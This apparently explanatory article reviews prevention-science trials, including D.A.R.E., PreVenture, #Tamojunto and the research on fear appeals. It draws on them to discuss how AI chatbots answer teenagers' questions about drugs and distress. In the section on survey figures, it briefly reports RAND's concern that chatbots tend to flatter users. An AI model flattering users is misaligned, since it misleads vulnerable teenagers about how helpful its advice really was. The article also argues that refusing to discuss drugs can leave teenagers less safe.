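# What prevention science implies for how AI systems give safety guidance to young people

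## What is prevention science, and why does it matter for chatbots that teenagers use?

Prevention science is the field that tests, mostly by trials, how to stop harmful behaviour or illness before it starts or worsens. Its researchers have spent about fifty years on school lessons, family programmes, counselling and public campaigns, many of them meant for teenagers. Teenagers now take the same subjects to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A 15-year-old might write, on a Thursday night: "everyone's doing molly at a party saturday and i think i'll try it, how much is safe". (Molly is a street name for the drug MDMA, or ecstasy.)

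A reply could refuse to discuss illegal drugs, or warn her that MDMA kills people. It could tell her that tablets vary widely in strength, that many contain something else, and that overheating is one of the main dangers. It could ask what she hopes the evening will be like, or whether she really wants to take the drug. Or it could refer her to a parent, a school nurse or a helpline. Most real replies would mix several of these. Teachers, doctors and advertisers have tried all of these approaches on teenagers, and researchers have measured the effects. Some approaches that adults find natural had no effect, and a few moved teenagers towards the behaviour they were meant to prevent, which researchers call a backfire or boomerang effect.

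The Society for Prevention Research's *What Is Prevention Science?* defines the field more broadly than messaging, giving it three jobs: to identify what raises or lowers the risk of a bad outcome, to develop programmes and assess whether they work, and to find out how to deliver them at scale. Bullying, for example, is a risk factor, and support from other people is a protective factor. Researchers first run an efficacy study to test whether a programme could work, then an effectiveness study to test whether it does work in ordinary use, with ordinary staff. Many programmes that pass the first test show weaker results in the second.

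### Universal, selective and indicated prevention

Prevention scientists sort programmes by whom they reach. *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry* traces this scheme to a 1983 proposal by Gordon. Universal prevention goes to everyone, as with fluoride in the water supply or an alcohol lesson for a whole school year. Selective prevention goes to groups with raised risk, such as children whose parents have a psychiatric disorder. Indicated prevention goes to individuals who already show signs of a problem. The National Academies' *Blueprint for a National Prevention Infrastructure for Mental, Emotional, and Behavioral Disorders* (2025) includes people engaging in high-risk behaviour in that category.

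According to the review *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part II*, indicated programmes have the strongest evidence that they work, but they require finding the right people first. Screening takes money and labour, and worries about stigma and privacy keep some young people away. Universal programmes avoid screening and reach large numbers cheaply, though most of those people would never have had the problem.

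The message about Saturday's party fits indicated prevention most closely. The girl reported her plan herself, without any screening. That plan makes her an at-risk adolescent, meaning a person aged about 13 to 17 who is already doing, or is likely to do, something that could seriously harm them, or who is being harmed. But the same chatbot also gets questions about MDMA from a classmate with a biology assignment, and the two messages may look alike. The company that runs the chatbot sets general rules for millions of users, so it has the reach of a universal programme even when a conversation resembles indicated prevention. This affects which evidence to consult, since a trial of lessons for a whole school year provides little evidence about how to reply to someone who already has a plan.

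### How to read the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people either to a programme or to a control group that does not get it. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is good evidence of the programme's effect. School researchers often randomly assign whole classes or schools rather than individual pupils, because pupils talk to each other.

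A programme's measured effect also depends on what the control group gets. *LARS&LISA*, an article on a school programme against depression, points out that programmes tend to look better when compared with nothing or a waiting list than with an alternative activity. A meta-analysis pools many trials into one average. That average is usually the best single number to have, but it reflects any faults in the trials and can hide that a programme helped some people and harmed others. Reviewers also used to produce conflicting lists of effective programmes, according to *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015). The Society for Prevention Research endorsed common standards partly for that reason.

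Correlations are a weaker guide than trials. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) give a financial example in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*. Financial knowledge and sensible financial behaviour had a correlation of 0.29 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but this fell to 0.09 when researchers measured the behaviour after the knowledge. Perhaps people learn about finance because they already handle money.

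Two measures of effect come up again and again. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of programme group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

If the programme group averages 52 on a well-being questionnaire, the control group averages 50 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2. With bell-shaped scores, the average student in the programme would then stand above about 58% of the control group, where a useless programme would give 50%. (Some studies report g, which is d with a small correction.)

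The odds ratio suits outcomes that either happen or do not. The odds of an event are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. A value of 1 means no difference. Albarracín and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely", a common shorthand that holds only for rare events. Suppose a programme encourages teenagers to tell an adult about a problem, with an odds ratio of 2. If 30% of the control group tell someone, the programme raises that to about 46%, or sixteen more teenagers in every hundred it reaches. If only 3% do, the programme raises it to about 6% with the same odds ratio, or three more in every hundred.

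Albarracín and colleagues use these labels for size:

| Label | d | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | below 0.2 | below 1.44 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.49 | 1.44 to 2.47 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.79 | 2.48 to 4.26 |
| Large | 0.8 or more | 4.27 or more |

When a programme makes an outcome rarer, the odds ratio is below 1, and readers need to take its reciprocal before using the table, so 0.5 is as strong an effect as 2. The table's labels are conventions. An effect that is negligible for an individual can still matter if it is real and beneficial, and if the message costs almost nothing and reaches millions.

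It also matters what the researchers measured. An attitude is an overall evaluation of doing something ("taking MDMA would be bad"). An intention is a decision to act ("I won't take it on Saturday"). Behaviour is what the person does on Saturday. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews how much of a change in attitudes or intentions carries over into behaviour. One meta-analysis it cites, by Webb and Sheeran, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. In a set of 11 experiments on physical activity, the effect was 0.45 on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour. Changing intentions does help to change behaviour, then, but a study that measures only intentions will probably make its programme look more effective than it is.

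Students' opinions of a programme are even weaker evidence that it changed their behaviour. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 20 schools to teach an alcohol course to 1,000 students, while 1,000 students in 20 other schools have their usual lessons. In January, 300 students in each group report that they got drunk in the past month. The course runs in February, and 90% of those who take it call it helpful. In April, the number who report getting drunk in the past month is 240 in each group. Drinking fell equally in both groups because the January answers covered the holidays. The odds ratio is 1, so the course had no effect on drunkenness, even though the school newsletter could truthfully report that students loved it and that drunkenness fell by a fifth.

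Real programmes can produce similar results. The article *Debate*, which argues for moving on from universal mental health programmes in schools, cites long-term effects of 0.07 on depression and 0.09 on anxiety. It also cites a review of group programmes in schools in which a third of the high-quality studies reported at least one negative outcome, such as more symptoms of distress. Harm caused by the help itself is called iatrogenic harm. Around half of those negative outcomes appeared only in subgroups, such as students who already had mental health problems when the programme began, so a whole-school average could easily have hidden them.

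### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

The most detailed recent survey is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the new Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. The institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports, from a separate survey, that 47% of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly.

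Schoolwork and fun are the most common uses, but personal questions are only somewhat less common. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI, 75% had asked it about their health or body and 48% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Among users aged 13 to 15, the figures were 60% and 39%. "AI" here includes the summaries at the top of search results, so some of these exchanges were hardly conversations. The health question is broad enough to cover both acne and overdoses.

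Most young people still prefer to talk to a person about their feelings. Only 5% of all the children said they would go to a chatbot first, but the share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower.

Surveys with narrower questions get lower numbers. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025, and that 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, meaning advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%. Since 18- to 21-year-olds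 did this more than younger respondents, the share among teenagers under 18 must be somewhat below 19.2%.

McBain and colleagues also found that use was more common among females than males, with an odds ratio of 2.10 after adjusting for other characteristics. That ratio would be consistent with use by roughly 25% of females and 14% of males. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.36 to 3.23. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

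About 92% of those who had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful. Like the 90% in the invented alcohol course, this figure doesn't measure whether anyone was better off a month later. It may also reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users, according to RAND's release.

Some of these users are at serious risk. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Students who used AI when in distress more often reported poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautions that researchers can't tell from the data whether AI use worsens distress or distressed students turn to AI. Either way, a chatbot that answers upset teenagers is often answering ones who need indicated prevention, so this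 uncertainty makes little difference to how its replies should be designed.

### What shapes a chatbot's reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, including medical references, drug forums and school leaflets. They then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want, which many companies set out in written rules for the model's behaviour. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, include a section for users under 18. Under that section, the model should not, for example, suggest that it has personal feelings for such a user.

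Other layers act at the moment of use. A system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before the user's first message, and it might include the fact that the user is 14. Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that scan messages and replies for particular content and can block an answer or set off an alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, with no separate model underneath. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signs such as when they are active and what topics they raise, so a wrong guess can leave a teenager with the adult version. Audits have begun to test how well these measures work.

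A company could apply a finding from prevention science at several of these points. If trials showed that a certain kind of warning backfires, the company could write a rule against it, train the model on better replies or add a line to the system prompt. A filter can block a reply about MDMA but cannot write a better one.

### How a chatbot differs from a poster or a lesson

Teenagers start the exchange with a chatbot themselves, usually because the question matters to them at that moment, whereas a poster about ecstasy or a timetabled drugs lesson reaches them whether or not they are thinking about drugs. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) give a hypothetical example of what they call a very common pattern: a girl lying awake at 2 a.m. over trouble with a friend opens an app because she does not want to wake her parents.

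The exchange is also private. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. They suggest, as quoted in Psychiatric News' *One in five adolescents uses chatbots for mental health advice* (2026), that this may avoid the stigma of confiding in adults or peers. Stigma and privacy are among the obstacles that keep young people out of indicated programmes, so teenagers who never meet a school counsellor may well use a chatbot. But it may also mean that no adult knows there is anything to follow up.

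A lesson has to suit thirty students at once, while a chatbot can adapt its reply to one person. It can ask a girl who is going to a party on Saturday whether she has taken MDMA before, whether she takes any medicine and who will be with her, and then use her answers to decide what to tell her. This makes it more like a counsellor than a poster, although results from counselling may not carry over to a chatbot. It can also adapt badly if she pushes back against a warning, because the next reply may leave out a fact she needs or repeat the warning more forcefully.

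## Does accurate information protect teenagers, do nothing, or encourage them?

In trials, facts alone have rarely changed how many teenagers use drugs, and courses in which pupils practise something have often done better. These results don't support a general rule that accurate facts protect teenagers, as writers of drug lessons have usually expected, or that they make drugs sound manageable, as critics have feared. But one course in Brazil seems to have led more children to start drinking after officials rewrote its alcohol lesson.

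### Facts alone, and the D.A.R.E. evaluations

The earliest school programmes taught pupils about the legal, biological and psychological effects of drugs. *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994) explains that their designers assumed young people use drugs because they know too little about the consequences, and will choose rationally once they know more. The research it reviews suggests that such courses can raise knowledge but are unlikely to improve attitudes or behaviour.

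By 1994 researchers had evaluated D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) more often than any other widely available drug prevention programme. The police and the school district in Los Angeles started it in 1983. A uniformed officer teaches 17 weekly lessons to children in their last year of elementary school, aged about 10 to 12. The lessons cover facts about drugs, but also ways to refuse an offer, self-esteem and stress, so D.A.R.E. is an imperfect test of teaching facts alone.

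Ringwalt and colleagues found 18 evaluations of D.A.R.E. and kept the eight that met their standards, including a comparison group and reliable measures. They then compared D.A.R.E.'s average effects just after the course with those of 25 other programmes for the same age group, which Nancy Tobler had pooled. Those programmes were either non-interactive, with a teacher mostly lecturing or leading a discussion, or interactive, with pupils working in small groups and practising how to refuse drugs. The figures are effect sizes (d), and a positive number means an improvement.

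| Outcome | D.A.R.E. | Non-interactive programmes | Interactive programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Attitudes to drugs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Use of alcohol, tobacco and marijuana | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

An effect of 0.42 means the average D.A.R.E. pupil knew more than about 66% of the comparison group. For drug use, the average pupil had a better outcome than about 52% of that group, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect.

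Few 11-year-olds use drugs, so even a good course could hardly reduce their drug use by the last lesson. Later follow-ups are a better test. In *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review*, Pan and Bai (2009) took the longest follow-up from each of 20 D.A.R.E. studies and found an average effect on drug use of 0.05. In the study with the longest follow-up, which tracked about a thousand people for ten years, the effect was −0.05.

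The course improved pupils' knowledge but not their behaviour, for fairly ordinary reasons. Pupils could do well on the knowledge test by remembering what the officer had just taught them, but to behave differently they had to remember it years later, believe it applied to them and act on it when a friend offered them a drink. Most of them also disapproved of drugs before the course began, so those who later used drugs probably didn't do so out of ignorance.

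Facts alone also did little in a small Dutch trial of 96 cannabis smokers aged 14 to 24. Nottage, East and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms*, a review of 32 studies. One group had a single hour on the effects of cannabis and took home a leaflet. The other had four weekly sessions that added personal feedback and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. After six months, the four-session group smoked about four fewer joints a week than at the start, while the information group showed no significant reduction. The extra attention from having more sessions may explain part of the difference.

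The researchers in these trials measured drug use, but facts can help in other ways. A girl who knows that MDMA can cause dangerous overheating may still take it, and later recognise that a friend needs an ambulance. The D.A.R.E. figures would not show that benefit because they cover knowledge, attitudes, skills and drug use, but not harm among pupils who took drugs. The evaluations also give little sign that facts encourage use, since D.A.R.E. pupils learned a good deal and used drugs no more than other children did. However, the officers mostly taught facts about harm, which few adults worry will tempt anyone.

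### Courses that practise skills

LifeSkills Training, an American course, teaches facts about drugs, ways to refuse them, and general personal and social skills. Nottage and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned schools with 1,372 seventh-graders (aged about 12 or 13). A year later, 4.3% of pupils who took LifeSkills alone had started smoking cannabis, compared with 7.9% in control schools. After five and a half years, the figures were 29.3% in the LifeSkills schools, some of which added family sessions, and 38.1% in the control schools. In another trial, researchers surveyed 3,597 pupils six years after the start of a similar 30-session course. About 4% of those who took the course smoked both cannabis and cigarettes weekly, compared with 8% of those who didn't.

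Unplugged, a European course, has 12 lessons: four on knowledge and attitudes, four on social skills and four on personal skills. *The #Tamojunto Drug Prevention Program in Brazilian Schools* (Sanchez, Valente and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of 7,079 pupils in seven countries in which the course reduced drunkenness and frequent cannabis use.

A skills course can still fail. Several trials have tested keepin' it REAL, a course of about ten lessons that teaches pupils to refuse drugs. According to Nottage and colleagues, a pilot with 316 pupils in Uruguay found an effect of 0.32 on cannabis smoking, but a trial with 5,522 pupils in Mexico found none. D.A.R.E. America has since adopted keepin' it REAL as its curriculum. *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) tested the version for fifth-graders, but the pandemic disrupted the study, and only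 24% of the 6,122 pupils completed a usable survey a year later. That is too few to show whether the new D.A.R.E. works better than the old one.

Interactive courses may also have done better in the table above partly because they were tested in small, closely supervised trials. University researchers ran most of the interactive programmes that Tobler pooled, while police officers across the country taught D.A.R.E. to millions. Ringwalt and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

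### PreVenture: matching the lesson to the pupil

PreVenture offers workshops only to pupils with certain personality traits, which makes it a selective programme. Patricia Conrod, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, developed it. Pupils answer 23 questions about four traits that raise the risk of drug problems: hopelessness, impulsivity, sensation seeking and anxiety sensitivity (roughly, a fear of feeling anxious). Those who score well above their school's average on a trait attend two 90-minute workshops with others who share it. A counsellor explains how the trait affects thoughts and actions, and the pupils practise noticing and questioning the thoughts that get them into trouble. For example, an anxious group works on catastrophic thinking, and a sensation-seeking group works on boredom.

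Conrod's team randomly assigned 31 Montreal schools, with 1,669 eligible pupils aged about 13, to PreVenture, a programme with three hours of workshops, or to their usual services, and surveyed the pupils every year. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that the yearly increase in substance use disorders was 35% lower in the PreVenture schools. CATIE, a Canadian health information organisation, reports an odds ratio of 0.79 in the fifth year and one case prevented for every 52 pupils in the programme. Those two figures would fit a rate of roughly 8% with the programme and 10% without it, which is a good result for such a short programme. However, the study identified cases with a screening questionnaire, and no clinician confirmed them.

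*Selective Personality-Targeted Intervention and the Escalation of Substance Use During Adolescence* (Lynch, Stewart and Conrod, 2025) reports results for individual drugs in the same trial. Each year, the odds of more frequent use grew 8% more slowly for alcohol, 25% more slowly for cannabis and 21% more slowly for tobacco in the PreVenture group than in the control group. The odds of using two or more illicit drugs every month grew 44% more slowly, but the PreVenture group had started with higher odds, so the control group may have been catching up. There was no clear effect on opioid use.

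An Australian trial lasted longer and is harder to interpret. *Effect of Selective Personality-Targeted Alcohol Use Prevention on 7-Year Alcohol-Related Outcomes* (Newton, Debenham and colleagues, 2022) followed 438 pupils from 14 schools until they were about 20. Relative to the control group, the PreVenture group's odds of any alcohol-related harm, such as getting into fights, fell by 19% a year. There was no clear difference in monthly binge drinking. Random assignment had produced badly matched groups, with 81% boys in one and 36% in the other, and alcohol-related harm was twice as common in the PreVenture group at the start. Only about half of the eligible participants took part in the late follow-ups.

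In both trials, much of the information was about the pupils themselves. A chatbot could do something similar by asking a teenager what she expects a drug to do for her, since a girl who hopes MDMA will ease her anxiety needs a different reply from one who is bored. It is unclear whether this would work without a trained counsellor and a room of similar teenagers.

### The Brazilian course that increased first drinking

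Brazil's Ministry of Health brought Unplugged into schools in 2013. *Efficacy evaluation of the school program Unplugged for drug use prevention* (Sanchez, Sanudo and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,185 students in classes with and without the program. The classes were not assigned at random, but the results were encouraging enough for the government to continue. The ministry then adapted the course, renamed it #Tamojunto, and removed material that its staff associated with a "war on drugs". In the alcohol lesson, they cut sentences telling pupils not to drink because it was unhealthy at their age and added discussion questions, including "Why do some people drink alcohol but not get drunk?"

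Sanchez and colleagues tested the #Tamojunto course in 72 schools, with pupils aged 12 and a half on average. Nine months after the first survey, pupils who had never drunk before the course were 30% more likely to have started than similar pupils in control schools (95% confidence interval 13% to 49%). If 30 in every 100 of those control pupils had started drinking, 39 in every 100 would have started with #Tamojunto. But pupils who took the course were 22% less likely to try inhalants for the first time.

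The researchers first suggested that the lessons had made pupils curious about alcohol. Two years later, in *Effectiveness evaluation of the school-based drug prevention program #Tamojunto2.0* (2019), Sanchez, Valente and colleagues argued more specifically that the adapted lesson had dropped the case for not drinking and concentrated on not getting drunk. This was a form of harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from a behaviour without making help conditional on stopping it. The researchers also reported that the extra risk had shrunk to 13% after 21 months.

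Officials had also cut teacher training by 30%, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for only 63% of the pupils who answered the first one. But poor training would more easily explain a useless course than a harmful one. In 2018 the ministry restored the European alcohol lesson. In a new randomised trial afterwards, pupils who took the course had about 22% lower odds of starting to drink, although binge drinking was no different. The reversal supports the researchers' explanation, but only indirectly, because no trial has compared the two versions in the same schools.

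The change mattered for 12-year-olds, many of whom had never had a drink. A lesson on how to avoid getting drunk may have given them the impression that adults expected them to drink. This concern does not apply to a 15-year-old who writes that she plans to take MDMA on Saturday, but some teenagers who ask a chatbot about MDMA have not decided to take it.

### Frank information about sex and alcohol

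American schools have argued for decades over whether sex education should promote only abstinence or should also explain condoms and other contraception. In *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned young people to abstinence programmes or to the usual services, and analysed about 2,000 of them. Four to six years later, about half of each group had never had sex, and those who had were the same age on average in both groups when they first did.

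Comprehensive sex education courses have a better record. Chin, Sipe and colleagues (2012) pooled 66 studies of them in *The Effectiveness of Group-Based Comprehensive Risk-Reduction and Abstinence Education Interventions*. Teenagers who took these courses were slightly less likely to be sexually active (odds ratio 0.84) and less likely to have unprotected sex (0.70). Many of these courses present abstinence as the safest choice and then explain protection for teenagers who do have sex. #Tamojunto's alcohol lesson no longer included the equivalent message that not drinking is the safest choice.

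Australian schools have tried openly teaching pupils how to reduce the harm from drinking. *Harm minimization in school drug education* (McBride, Farringdon and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 2,300 pupils in Perth for 32 months. Some of them took the School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP), a classroom course taught in two phases over two years. After each phase, the pupils who took the course were drinking about 31% less than the comparison group. The gap in drinking then narrowed, but at the last follow-up they still reported 23% less harm from their own drinking than the comparison group did.

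Climate Schools, another Australian course, teaches about alcohol and cannabis through online cartoon stories. *Internet-based prevention for alcohol and cannabis use* (Newton, Teesson and colleagues, 2010) tested it with 764 pupils. Those who took it drank less and drank to excess less often, but they did not report less harm from alcohol. Neither Australian course seems to have encouraged drinking, so the goal of harm reduction cannot by itself explain what happened in Brazil. The rest of the lesson probably matters, and the number of pupils who already drink may matter too.

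### The case against harm reduction for minors

Many people who accept harm reduction for adults object to it for children, partly because of the law. A 15-year-old cannot legally buy alcohol in most countries, and MDMA is illegal for almost everyone. A school or company that explains how to take MDMA more safely can look like an accomplice. Parents who would forbid the drug also have no say in the conversation. These are serious reasons for a company to be careful, but they don't show which reply would leave the girl safer on Saturday.

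A stronger objection is that adolescents' brains are still developing, so even a safer first use is worse than waiting. Newton and colleagues write that risky drinking causes lasting deficits in brain development up to the age of 25. They also cite an estimate that the risk of alcohol use disorder is 9% lower for each year a person delays starting to drink. Some of that difference may arise because impulsive teenagers are more likely both to drink early and to have problems later. But delay would be worth encouraging even if it caused only part of the difference, and a reply that contains only safety tips does not encourage it.

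Critics also worry that if an adult offers tips for taking a drug, a teenager may conclude that the adult thinks taking it is acceptable, or that everyone does it. #Tamojunto is the best evidence for this worry, while SHAHRP is good evidence that such advice doesn't always have this effect. Both courses concerned alcohol, which most of the pupils would legally be able to buy within a few years.

Few trials have tested this for illegal drugs. Nottage and colleagues found few harm-reduction programmes for cannabis and even fewer evaluations. In one Canadian trial, young adults received brief advice about the health risks of cannabis. The share who inhaled deeply or held their breath, which increases exposure to smoke, fell from 78% to 52% in three months. There was no significant fall among those who got general health advice. In an American trial, 149 young adults joined social media groups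 for eight weeks, and those whose coaches posted about safer cannabis use smoked no less than those who read about other things. These results are a weak guide to the question about the party, because nobody in either trial was under 18 and cannabis is far less likely than MDMA to kill someone in an evening.

### Refusing, giving safety facts and giving operational detail

None of these trials tested a chatbot's replies, but they can inform which replies a company should allow. The sex education and Australian alcohol trials suggest that frank information doesn't usually lead teenagers to use drugs, which weakens the case for refusing to discuss MDMA. A refusal also leaves the girl with whatever her friends have told her, and she may not ask again if something goes wrong at the party.

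Giving safety facts is easier to justify when a teenager already plans to take a drug. These facts include the unpredictable strength of tablets, the danger of mixing drugs, the signs of overheating and when to call an ambulance. The D.A.R.E. results give little reason to expect them to change her mind, so a company should judge them by whether they would help her or a friend on the night. The Brazilian trials suggest that the reply should also say plainly that not taking the drug is the safest choice. It can do this in one sentence, without a lecture or a frightening story.

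Operational detail is information that makes a drug easier to get, take or hide, such as where to buy it, how to strengthen its effect, or how to hide it from a parent. The case for harm reduction doesn't cover this information, because it makes drug use easier without making it safer.

Her question, "how much is safe", falls between safety information and instructions for use. Some services for adults discuss doses, and a lower dose generally carries less risk. But a figure in milligrams is little use to someone who doesn't know what is in her tablet, and a 15-year-old first-time user could easily take it as permission. A model can truthfully tell her that no amount is reliably safe and explain why, which gives her the useful part of the answer without a number to aim for.

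The same facts need different handling when a young person has no plan to drink or take drugs. A student with a biology assignment can have a full explanation of how MDMA raises body temperature, without advice on taking it. A 12-year-old who asks what being drunk feels like is closer to the pupils in the #Tamojunto trial, and a model that offers unrequested tips for drinking without getting drunk would repeat the lesson that the ministry withdrew. It will often be unclear which of these people is asking. Listing the signs of overheating does little harm if the wrong person reads it, but recommending a dose could do a good deal of harm.

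## Does frightening teenagers keep them safe?

Frightening messages usually shift people's attitudes and intentions slightly in the intended direction, and they work better when they also offer an effective way to reduce the danger. It is less clear that they change behaviour, and few of the studies involved teenagers. Scared Straight, a programme that relied on fear, made teenagers more likely to break the law.

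A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to motivate people to protect themselves. Examples include a photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet and a reply that tells the girl with the party on Saturday that MDMA kills people. The early drug lessons also covered harm, but they presented it as facts to learn, whereas a fear appeal depends on people feeling that the harm could happen to them.

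### How fear can lead to action or to denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why fear appeals sometimes work and sometimes fail. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) calls it the most widely accepted framework designed for such messages. In the model, a listener makes two judgements, one after the other.

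Suppose a 16-year-old who vapes every day hears that vaping damages the lungs. He first judges the threat by how bad the damage would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to him (susceptibility). If he thinks the damage is trivial or only happens to older people, he stops paying attention and nothing changes. If he takes the threat seriously, he becomes afraid and then judges whether he can avert it. He considers whether a step such as quitting would protect his lungs (response efficacy) and whether he could manage it (self-efficacy).

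If he believes both, he tries to deal with the danger, perhaps by looking for a way to quit. Witte calls this danger control. But if he has already tried to quit three times and failed, he may feel he can do nothing about the danger and deal with the fear instead. He may avoid the subject, decide the risks are exaggerated, or tell himself that he vapes less than his friends. Witte calls this fear control. It can include reactance, the urge to restore a freedom he feels is being taken away. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves they can text safely.

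A more frightening message would not help someone who feels unable to quit, because it adds fear without offering a way to quit. Witte's model therefore implies that anyone using a fear appeal should include efficacy information, by telling listeners what to do, that it works and that they can do it.

### The average effect of a fear appeal

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person who got the frightening message would therefore score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

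The effect varied with the message and, less clearly, with the audience:

| Message or audience | Samples | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With efficacy information | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without efficacy information | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time act | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated act | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High school students | 17 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
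| Children | 13 | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.53 |

Frightening messages with efficacy information had about twice the effect of those without it. Those without it still had a small positive effect on average, so Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the stronger claim that such messages backfire. These comparisons are between different experiments, so the messages with efficacy information may also have been better in other ways.

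The difference between one-time and repeated acts matters for teenagers because most of what adults warn them about is repeated. Getting vaccinated takes one decision, while a teenager who wants to stop vaping has to decide again every time a friend offers a vape. The girl who asked about MDMA faces something closer to a single decision, although she may have to make it several times on Saturday night.

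Making a moderately frightening message more frightening does not seem to make it more effective. Across 21 samples that tested at least three levels of threat, the difference in effect between the highest and middle levels was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. So if a teenager shrugs off a chatbot's warning, there is little reason to expect a better result from repeating it more forcefully.

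Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, but this conclusion concerns averages across groups of experiments. The least promising group was 18 samples whose messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, with an average effect of −0.11 (interval −0.41 to 0.18). In one of these samples, a message about drunk driving moved attitudes in the wrong direction (−1.07) among people strongly committed to it, but this result came from only 45 people. The evidence of a backfire isn't firm, but it is a reason for caution with a teenager who is proud of taking risks.

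### The dispute over fear without a way out

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used a much stricter test. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that people got a stronger or weaker threat, with or without a good way to avert it. Only six studies qualified. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). Witte's model predicts this pattern, although six studies are few for such a general conclusion.

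Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to examine which kind of efficacy information helps. They found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Messages that said the recommended step works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they could carry out the step made no detectable difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without).

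However, only one experiment in the collection varied encouragement separately from the claim that the recommended step works. Encouragement may help in some untested cases. Still, a teenager who has failed to quit has little reason to believe a chatbot that tells him he can, and a truthful account of what has worked for other people is probably more useful.

The argument over fear appeals became heated after Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) wrote that such appeals change behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". They particularly criticised the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarised their two main grounds as being that no convincing experiment showed that fear appeals work on people who doubt they can change, and that smokers doubt they can quit. If both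 are true, the pictures should make most smokers defensive.

At least seven replies followed. Malouff agreed about the value of experiments but questioned what should count as evidence. Critics also accused Kok and colleagues of a one-sided reading of the research, according to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, an article on an injury-prevention programme that uses fear appeals.

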